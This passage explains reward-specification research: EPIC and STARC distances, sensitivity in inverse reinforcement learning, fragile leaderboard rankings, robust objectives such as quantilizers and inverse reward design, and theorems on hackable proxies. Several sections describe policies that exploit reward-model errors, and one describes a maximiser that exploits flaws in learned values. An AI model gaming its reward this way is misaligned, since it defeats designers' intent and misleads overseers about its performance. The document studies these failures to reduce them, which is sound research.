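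In experiments from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would perform, even in environments not used to learn the reward. But EPIC samples states and actions independently, so many of the transitions it compares could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be badly wrong on transitions unlike its training data, so including impossible ones can make the distance inaccurate.

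EPIC is also affected by the third harmless change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that moving reward among the possible results of actions can produce two reward functions that rank all policies identically yet have an EPIC distance close to 1.

*STARC* (2023) introduced distances that ignore all three changes. The version that Skalse and Abate use has three steps:

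1. For each reward function, consider all the functions that shaping and moving reward among results can turn it into, and take the one with the smallest sum of squared rewards.
2. Divide every reward by the square root of that sum, so that both functions have the same overall size.
3. Measure the ordinary straight-line distance between the two results and halve it.

The distance is 0 only if the two functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 only if they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated functions, meaning functions at right angles, are about 0.71 apart.

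For a chatbot that chooses among a few fixed answers to one prompt, the first step subtracts the mean reward. STARC and EPIC then give the same result if EPIC samples each answer equally often. The table compares three reward functions for such a chatbot.

| Reward function | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Best answer | Distance from the first function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 0 | A | 0 |
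| Second | 9 | 10 | 0 | B | 0.09 |
| Third | 10 | 0 | 9 | A | 0.82 |

The second function is very close to the first but has a different best answer. If the first is the true reward, training on the second loses only 1 point out of 10. The third function is far from the first, although it has the same best answer. Optimising it fully would do no harm, but a policy that moved from B to C on the way to A would lose 9 points of true reward, and it would stay at C if training stopped too early.

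STARC comes with a guarantee that explains this pattern. Suppose a policy changes in a way that does not lower its return under the substitute reward. The true return it loses is then at most

U × (highest possible true return − lowest possible true return) × distance

where U is the same for all pairs of reward functions in a given environment. There is a matching lower limit, so whenever the distance is large, some change of policy that looks acceptable under the substitute reward does serious damage under the true one. Skalse and Abate report that EPIC has neither guarantee in this form. The upper limit is only as useful as U is small, and the theorem says that such a constant exists, not that it is small.

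To calculate a STARC distance exactly, a developer needs to know how the environment responds to each action. For language models, developers would have to estimate any distance from a sample of answers, which could miss the rare answers that training steers the model toward.

### Small errors in inferring a reward

Skalse and Abate used STARC to study a different kind of sensitivity. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a researcher infers what reward someone is pursuing from how they behave. This requires assumptions about the person, including how strongly they discount the future. Published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so any assumed rate is likely to be at least slightly wrong.

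Skalse and Abate prove that an error in the discount factor γ, however small, can lead to a STARC distance of up to 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards. Their theorem covers any model of behaviour that potential-based shaping leaves unchanged, including the three most common models, and applies to any environment where actions affect what happens next.

Suppose Ines can walk straight home or stop at a café on the way, and she always stops. Her true reward for stopping is 5 points on arrival, and her discount factor is 0.91, but the researcher assumes 0.90. A second reward function adds 900 points for entering the café and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With the assumed discount factor, these changes cancel, because 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0. The researcher therefore can't tell from this behaviour which of the two reward functions is correct.

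With her real discount factor of 0.91, the additions come to 900 − 910 = −10, so stopping is worth −5 points. A robot that used the second reward with the correct γ would therefore walk her past the café. If the researcher's error in γ were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, a bonus and penalty a hundred times larger would have the same effect.

A similar theorem covers errors about how the environment works. For example, suppose a robot on a slippery floor tries to go right, and moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. One reward function gives 1 point for each move. Another takes away 1 point for moving straight right and gives 2 points for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both functions treat the other directions in the same mirrored way, they agree on the average reward for each action on this floor, so we cannot tell from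 the robot's behaviour which one it follows. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves straight, the first function rewards going right and the second penalises it.

Many models assume that people choose better actions more often but not always, with a parameter for how random their choices are. Setting this parameter to the wrong value is also harmless, because it does not change the inferred order of policies.

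These theorems describe the worst case. They allow any reward function, even a strange one that gives Ines 900 points for entering a café and takes away 1,000 for leaving. A researcher who considered only simple or moderate rewards would exclude it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such restrictions may avoid the problem, provided the true reward also satisfies them. Observing the same person in several environments may also help distinguish between candidate reward functions.

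The theorems show that a nearly correct model of behaviour does not by itself guarantee a nearly correct reward, but they show little about how large the error usually is. There is some evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrank as the models improved, which the worst-case theorems do not guarantee. Neither the theorems nor the experiments apply directly to a designer who writes a reward function by hand, because that designer does not infer the reward from behaviour.

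### How few votes decide a ranking

When a ranking comes from people's judgments, a team can also check how few of those judgments must be removed to change it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this for public leaderboards of language models in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*. On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes, or 0.003 percent of the total, was enough to change which model came first.

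Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues use a shortcut. They compare one model inside the top group with one outside it, starting with the pair whose scores are closest. A formula estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between the two. The program removes the votes that contribute most, refits all the Bradley–Terry scores and checks whether the order has changed. For about 50,000 votes, this took less than three minutes on a laptop. The removed votes don't have to involve either model in the pair, because votes between other models can shift the pair's scores indirectly.

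Any reversal the method finds is real, because the final step recalculates the scores exactly. If it finds none, a small set of decisive votes could still exist, because the formula for choosing them is approximate.

MT-bench was notably more robust than Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because MT-bench uses carefully written questions and expert judges. Rankings based on human votes were not consistently more fragile than rankings based on language models' judgments.

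First place is often fragile because two models are nearly tied, which an ordinary margin of error would also show. But a lead can exceed the margin of error and still depend on a small share of the votes. Suppose people compare two models N times, where N is large, and one wins by twice the standard error of the difference in votes. If the models are closely matched, that standard error is about √N, so the lead is about 2√N votes, and removing slightly more than that many of the leader's wins reverses the result.

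| Votes cast | Lead of two standard errors | Share of votes to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

The lead is equally significant in both rows, but the larger poll looks ten times more fragile by the data-dropping measure. The margin of error shows how the lead could change if a different random set of people had voted, while the data-dropping measure is based on the most damaging removal of data possible, which would almost never happen by chance.

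The second kind of fragility matters when someone has to decide which votes to count. Leaderboard operators may filter out suspected bots, careless voters or duplicate prompts, and any of these filters could remove a small but one-sided set of votes. They also have to decide how to treat ties. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, but its developers have also suggested leaving ties out. If 0.003 percent of the votes can decide first place, a reader should not put much weight on who holds it.

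### A procedure for a team

These measurements fit together in a sequence that an ordinary team could follow for a system that selects people.

1. Write down the goal in words, and list every target, cut-off, time window and set of weights that the team could defend to someone the system turns down. Do this before looking at any results.
2. Train the current specification several times to find out how many selections change for no reason other than chance.
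3. Score the same people under the other specifications, first changing one choice at a time and then combining the choices that mattered. Compare the lists of people selected, not only the accuracy.
4. Count the stable cases, and check which groups gain and lose among the rest. Look for the best and worst result for each group as well as the average.
5. If the labels come from people's judgments, find out how few of them would have to go before the result changed.

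Suppose a hospital uses a model to select patients for 300 places. Retraining the model replaces about 10 of the selected patients, moving the start of the follow-up window replaces 12, and changing the label replaces 120. Moving the window has little more effect than retraining, so the hospital can leave it alone and focus on the label. If 170 patients are selected under every label, the hospital can justify selecting them without deciding which label is best.

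For a system that acts, the team would compare policies instead of lists. It can first calculate the distances between the candidate reward functions, then train policies on those that are far apart and score each policy under every reward function. Two reward functions that are close together may still be worth testing if the policies are likely to reach situations that the sample did not cover.

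The weak point is the first step, because someone has to decide which specifications are defensible. Each specification added to the list either increases the number of ambiguous cases or leaves it unchanged. A company can therefore make its system look stable by listing three versions of nearly the same label, and a critic can make it look arbitrary by adding a label that nobody would seriously use. The hospital's list, for example, includes ranking by total costs alone. Someone who thinks the original study ruled that out would drop it, and would probably find more stable cases in the same data.

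Which candidates belong on the list depends partly on what the programme is for, so no calculation can settle it. A team can at least test whether each candidate measures what it should, using evidence from outside the model, such as the blood tests that exposed the problem with costs. It can also ask the people the system affects what they would add. If the team publishes the list with a reason for each inclusion and omission, someone who disagrees can change it and rerun the comparison.

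## Whether an objective can be made robust

A team whose results depend heavily on how the target quantity is specified may look for a less sensitive objective. Researchers have proposed several remedies. Each reduces some kinds of sensitivity but also gives up some performance or depends on a further choice, such as a scale, a starting point or a list of candidates.

### Acting only where the specifications agree

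The most cautious remedy is to act only on comparisons that every acceptable specification supports. The economist Amartya Sen took this approach to inequality, which people measure in different ways. If one country's incomes are more equal than another's by every acceptable measure, nobody needs to decide which measure is best. If the measures conflict, Sen leaves the two countries unranked, and a ranking with such gaps is called a *partial ordering*.

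The gaps can be large. Suppose the targets are normally distributed and any two have the same correlation. The table shows the share of pairs of people who stay unranked because the targets disagree about their order.

| Correlation between targets | Unranked pairs, two targets | Unranked pairs, three targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% |

In a hospital with 10,000 patients, 300 places and two targets correlated at 0.9, about 180 patients rank in the top 3 percent on both targets. Another 240 do so on only one, and the hospital still needs some other way to choose which of them get the remaining 120 places.

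Requiring agreement also means that one bad specification can exclude someone who ranks high on all the others. If patients must rank high on both cost and illness, a very ill patient with small bills does not qualify by agreement. Black patients in the data from Obermeyer and colleagues had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so this rule would keep some of the original bias. The consequences of not selecting people when specifications disagree also depend on the setting, since a taxpayer who ranks high on only one specification avoids an audit, while such a patient goes without extra care.

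### Maximising the worst score

A system that has to choose a policy can score each one under every specification and pick the policy whose lowest score is highest. This protects against the worst case, but the result depends on the units of the scores. In the table, the last two columns double all the scores under specification 2.

| Policy | Specification 1 | Specification 2 | Lowest score | Specification 2, doubled | Lowest score after doubling |
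|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Doubling the scores changes the winner from A to B. A designer might double them without much thought, because doing so never changes which policy is best under specification 2 alone. People who disagreed about which specification to use must now agree on how many points on one are worth a point on the other.

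Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that the choice of zero point also matters. Suppose a robot can cross a river by bridge or tunnel. The bridge scores 10 under one reward function and 3 under another, while the tunnel scores 4 and 5. The bridge's lowest score is 3 and the tunnel's is 4, so under the worst-case rule the robot takes the tunnel. If the designer measures scores relative to the bridge, the bridge scores 0 and 0 and the tunnel −6 and +2, so the robot takes the bridge. The option used as the zero point is always chosen unless another option beats it under every specification. If the status quo is the zero point, the robot therefore makes a change only when all the specifications support it, much as under Sen's method.

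A designer could try to fix both problems by making every scale run from 0 for the worst available policy to 1 for the best, but the winner can then depend on a policy that nobody would choose. For example, B wins if a third policy scores 0 under both specifications, but A wins if the third policy scores 0 under the first and 0.4 under the second. The worst-case rule is easier to defend when the specifications already share a meaningful unit, such as lives or euros.

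### Treating the written objective as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose *inverse reward design*, a method that treats the written function as evidence of what the designer wants in those situations and leaves the robot uncertain about all others.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they are thinking of. If r is the true reward function, the probability that the designer writes r′ is proportional to

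e^(β × true reward earned in training by a robot that follows r′)

where a larger β means a more skilful designer (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). Bayes' rule then turns the written function into a probability for each possible true one.

Suppose a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, and her training map has none. The true value of crossing a lava square could be −10, 0 or +10 points. The training map gives no reason to favour any of these values, so the robot assigns each a probability of one third. A shortcut across one lava square would save three steps, worth 1 point each. The lava's average value is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. In the worst case the shortcut scores 3 − 10 = −7 points, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes round.

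Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined their method with worst-case planning and tested it on maps with 5 percent lava. Their robot entered the lava less often than a literal robot, which followed the written reward exactly. In another test, two sensors agreed about every square in training, but on the new map lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. Their robot went to the target that both sensors recognised. It also avoided lava when it had only raw measurements and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when software that had categories only for dirt, grass and targets classified each square first. The software sometimes classified lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot had more difficulty inferring the possible rewards from squares that were already classified.

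The robot also avoids good surprises, so it would keep away from an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason that it keeps away from lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases. The method also needs a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and it assumes that the designer's mistakes follow a simple pattern. The researchers left systematic errors for later work, so a designer who consistently undervalued safety in the training environment itself could still mislead the robot.

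*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several environments. Designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the method treats all of them as evidence about one true reward. This reduces the designers' work because they no longer need a single function that suits every environment.

### Using several reward models

Developers who learn a reward from judgments can train several reward models and average their scores. This removes errors that differ between the models, but not errors they share. If each of k models has an error variance of s² and any two errors have a correlation of c, the error variance of the average is

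s² × [c + (1 − c)/k]

Developers cannot observe this error directly, so they often use disagreement among the models as a warning sign. The expected variance among the models' scores is s²(1 − c). The table gives both quantities for ten models, as a share of s².

| Correlation between errors | Error variance left after averaging | Visible disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 50% |
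| 0.9 | 91% | 10% |

Averaging reward models hardly helps when they share most of their errors, yet the scores look very reliable. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, partly because the models make similar mistakes.

Banerjee and colleagues make training more cautious by strengthening the KL penalty for answers whose scores vary most. The best policy then gives each answer its starting probability times e^(score/(βσ²)), where σ² is the variance of that answer's score. They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 without it for each of seven combinations of chatbot and reward model. For GPT-2, a small language model, the chance that a policy ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29 to 5 percent. Across all seven combinations, that chance fell by 5 to 29 percentage points, with no significant difference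 in average reward.

This is good evidence that the method reduces the danger from random errors, but the tests provide little evidence about shared ones. In six of the seven combinations, Banerjee and colleagues drew each score at random from an interval centred on the true reward, so the errors averaged zero by design.

Instead of averaging the rewards, a developer can train a policy to cover several of them. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, draw a reward function at random from a set of possible ones, have the policy write n answers, and count only the best answer under that reward. Suppose there are two possible rewards. Answer A is the only good one under the first, which has probability p, and answer B is the only good one under the second. If the policy writes A with probability x and n = 2, the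 objective is

p × [1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − x²]

which is highest at x = p. If p falls from 51 to 49 percent, the policy's share of A answers also falls from 51 to 49 percent. A policy that maximises average reward without a KL penalty would switch from always A to always B.

This makes the policy less sensitive but also less likely to satisfy a user who sees only one answer. If p is 90 percent, always answering A satisfies the user 90 percent of the time, while answering A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent does so only 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Someone must also supply the probabilities, and n becomes part of the specification. With n = 3, the share of A answers falls to 75 percent.

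### Optimising less hard

Another approach keeps the target but limits how strongly training can optimize for it. The KL penalty does this by keeping the policy near its starting point, although in the earlier example the probability of a bad answer still rose from 0.1 percent to 96 percent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) lists another option, the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a trusted starting policy might take, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. For example, a chatbot could write 100 answers and choose randomly among the ten with the highest scores.

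A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the starting policy. If one in a thousand of the starting policy's answers is bad but gets the highest possible score, a quantilizer with q = 10 percent gives such an answer at most one time in a hundred. The table shows how much this protection reduces performance if the scores follow a normal distribution and are otherwise accurate.

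| Fraction kept (q) | Average gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 100% |

Keeping the top 10 percent instead of the top 0.1 percent gives up about half of the gain. The protection also weakens if the system repeats the procedure at every step. Choosing from the top half ten times in a row could make a particular sequence of actions 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. A quantilizer also inherits the starting policy's faults, so it offers little protection against harm that policy often causes.

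Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when a developer can learn to pick a good answer from a starting model's candidates without being given a reward model. If at least a tenth of the model's answers are good, about 46 candidates will include a good one with 99 percent probability, but recognising it is harder. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a developer can learn to do so from finite data only if the possible reward functions are not too varied. If these functions allow every pattern of right and wrong answers across any number of prompt-answer pairs, judgments on some pairs give no information about the rest. The proof assumes that every answer is either right or wrong and that the true reward is among the possible functions, so the guarantee is lost if the true reward was left out, as with inverse reward design.

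### Choosing a rule by its properties

A team can list the changes that should make no difference, then choose a rule that those changes don't affect, instead of arguing about each result. For example, adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the other answers' chances under a maximal lottery, and a Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

A team could keep the choice of units from affecting the result by multiplying the scores instead of taking the lowest. In the earlier example, A gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and B gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Doubling one scale doubles both products, so B wins in any units. The economist and mathematician John Nash derived this rule for bargaining, where each score measures a gain over what happens without an agreement. But the team still has to set that zero point, which can change the winner. If doing nothing would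 already score 0.3 under specification 2, the gains there shrink to 0.2 and 0.1. A then gets 0.12 and B gets 0.09, so A wins.

A team could remove both units and zero points by using only the order in which each specification ranks the policies. Combining these rankings is like combining votes, so Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting applies. Suppose there are at least three policies and the rule must turn any set of rankings into one overall ranking. If the rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of policies without regard to other policies, it must always copy the same specification's ranking. Listing desirable properties makes the choice of rule easier to inspect, but the team may still have to decide which property to give up.

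### Settling the choice by procedure

Since no formula settles every dispute, some researchers focus on how an organisation justifies its choice. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions that prompt a team to consider and record whether the prediction task is legitimate and the data suit it. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) sets a more demanding standard, under which the adviser's justification must convince the people who receive the advice, and the adviser must actively look for as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. Even then, the justification is only provisional. On this view, a risk score like COMPAS is illegitimate if its providers hide relevant criticisms, however well it predicts. The paper concedes that "active search" may seem too vague a requirement.

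A procedure of this kind can expose a poor target before anyone relies on it, but two careful teams could still choose different ones.

Another possibility is not to predict at all. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and then make decisions about them. It illustrates the problems with these systems through an imaginary American state that replaces the minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Accidents are rare, so the developers predict speeding violations instead. Neighbourhood and wealth turn out to predict risk, families move to improve their scores, and teenagers who pass drive less carefully because they believe they are safe.

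Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 likely examples of such systems and studied eight of the most consequential, including COMPAS and the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues had examined. They checked each system for seven flaws, such as using a poor proxy, confusing prediction with the effect of a decision, and giving people no adequate way to contest a result. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system, and concluded that developers should have to justify such systems before using them, so that critics no longer have to prove harm afterwards.

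The eight cases are not a random sample, and some of the evidence comes from similar systems or from Wang and colleagues' own analysis. They argue that technical changes cannot easily fix the seven flaws, but the combined health label removed most of the measured disparity in the hospital algorithm. That change addressed only one of the flaws. In their February 2023 draft, they called these systems "presumptively illegitimate", but they narrowed that sentence in the published version to claim that the systems fail on their own terms. They accept that the case for abandoning prediction depends on the stakes and is much weaker for holiday advertisements than for pretrial detention.

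One alternative they suggest is a partial lottery, which picks at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Like a quantilizer, it limits how much depends on exact scores. Suppose the hospital holds a draw for its 300 places among the top 1,000 patients, instead of choosing the top 300. If it then switches to a target with a correlation of 0.9, about 310 of the 1,000 no longer qualify for the draw, but each loses only a 30 percent chance of a place. The switch redirects about 93 places on average, compared with 120 without the lottery. But the lottery lowers the average selected patient's score from 2.27 to 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and gives the sickest patient the same 30 percent chance as the thousandth.

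Even with a lottery, someone has to set the minimum standard. Wang and colleagues also suggest returning to simple categories, such as age or occupation, but acknowledge that well-organised groups may secure favourable treatment. An agency that stops predicting can therefore avoid many of the flaws, but it still has to specify who qualifies.

### Is human value fragile?

The same question arises for AI systems powerful enough to shape the whole future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that human value is fragile. It has many components, and leaving out any one of several could make the future almost worthless. A system with every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay one ideal experience forever. If it placed no value on reality, it might produce the feeling of making discoveries or helping friends without any real discoveries or friends.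 If it placed no value on consciousness, it might make real discoveries with no conscious being to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent system would have no reason to call this a mistake, because people judge such a future to be empty by human values. The system also would not need human boredom to succeed. It could explore just enough to find the best option, then repeat that option indefinitely.

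How much value is lost when an objective omits one component depends partly on how the components combine. Suppose value has ten equally important components, each at 1, and one falls to zero. Total value drops by a tenth if it is the sum of the components, and to zero if it is their product. Small errors also compound in a product, since ten components at 90 percent give only 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, of the full value. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because consciousness and contact with reality seem to work more like factors in a product, but a few examples cannot establish that most components do. In the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, omitting half the attributes reduced value by about 30 percent in one case and could reduce it without limit in others.

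Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, doubts that small errors in an AI's values would ruin everything. She points out that the usual examples involve a person who writes down a list of values and forgets one entirely. A person describing a face in words might forget the nostrils, but a machine-learning system trained on faces generates convincing faces. Values learned from many examples might similarly have much smaller errors than values written by hand.

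Grace also questions the assumption that one system will suddenly take over with permanently fixed values. If AI gains influence gradually, people can correct it, and the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than its influence grows. Companies and political systems already pursue aims that differ from broad human values, and laws and social pressure partly keep them in check. She considers these empirical questions about the size of different effects and says she has seen little analysis of them.

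A reader answered that a maximiser would look for errors in its learned model of morality and exploit them. This is a serious problem for the comparison with faces, because a system that generates typical faces stays close to its examples, while one that searches for the highest "face score" may find something nobody would recognise as a face. The experiments on correlated proxies show that learned and hand-written rewards can both fail in this way, but not how much of human value would survive, so Grace's point about the lack of measurement still holds.

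More recent work distinguishes a ruined future from one that merely falls short. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that even a world of abundance with no obvious catastrophe could miss most of the value it might have had, though it could still be wonderful in absolute terms. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against concluding that a narrow target is almost impossible to hit. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them.

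### A theorem about safe proxies

Skalse and colleagues ask a more precise question: when is it certain that improving a policy by one reward function can never make it worse by another? They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the two functions. Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement under the first function but is a loss under the second.

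A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, omitting the kitchen can't cause such a reversal as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because it never gains by cleaning fewer rooms in total.

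This safety disappears once the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The robot's average reward is 1 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second, while the owner's is 1 for the first and 1.5 for the second, so the two rewards now rank the policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or at least one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Policies with equal returns therefore lie on flat surfaces in the space of these frequencies. If two reward functions rank policies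 differently and neither gives every policy the same return, either their surfaces cross or their returns increase in opposite directions. In both cases, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other.

Escaping the theorem requires a set of policies that does not allow small changes in every direction.

| Policies allowed | Can different, non-constant rewards be unhackable? |
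|---|---|
| All policies, including random ones | No |
| All policies within a fixed margin of the best | No |
| All nearly deterministic policies | No |
| Finite sets, such as all deterministic policies | Yes, for some pairs |
| Infinite sets that don't allow changes in every direction | Sometimes |

Restricting the system to nearly optimal policies does not help, because such a set still contains many small variations. Restricting it to a finite set of policies helps only if the designer also finds a suitable proxy. With deterministic cleaning, for example, a reward for two rooms was safe but a reward for one was not. Safety can also depend on how much each room is really worth. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a robot that values them equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 rather than 2, the robot wrongly ranks cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning the kitchen alone.

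*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a much smaller set of just two policies, a trusted reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. Its guarantee is that the repaired and true rewards cannot rank these two in opposite orders. This may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether the final system improves on the reference, but training could still pass through worse policies.

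The theorem doesn't support the strongest version of the fragility argument, because it counts any reversal, however small or unlikely. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would count as hackable because some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, although a robot is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring losses below some size or weighting each reversal by how likely it is to come up in training. The later bound by Skalse and Abate partly addresses the problem by limiting the loss when two reward functions are close.

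The theorem implies that a designer who doesn't restrict a robot's policies cannot give it a simple reward for one narrow task and be certain that improving at the task never conflicts with people's wider values. The only exceptions are rewards that rank policies exactly as those values do and rewards that give every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it.
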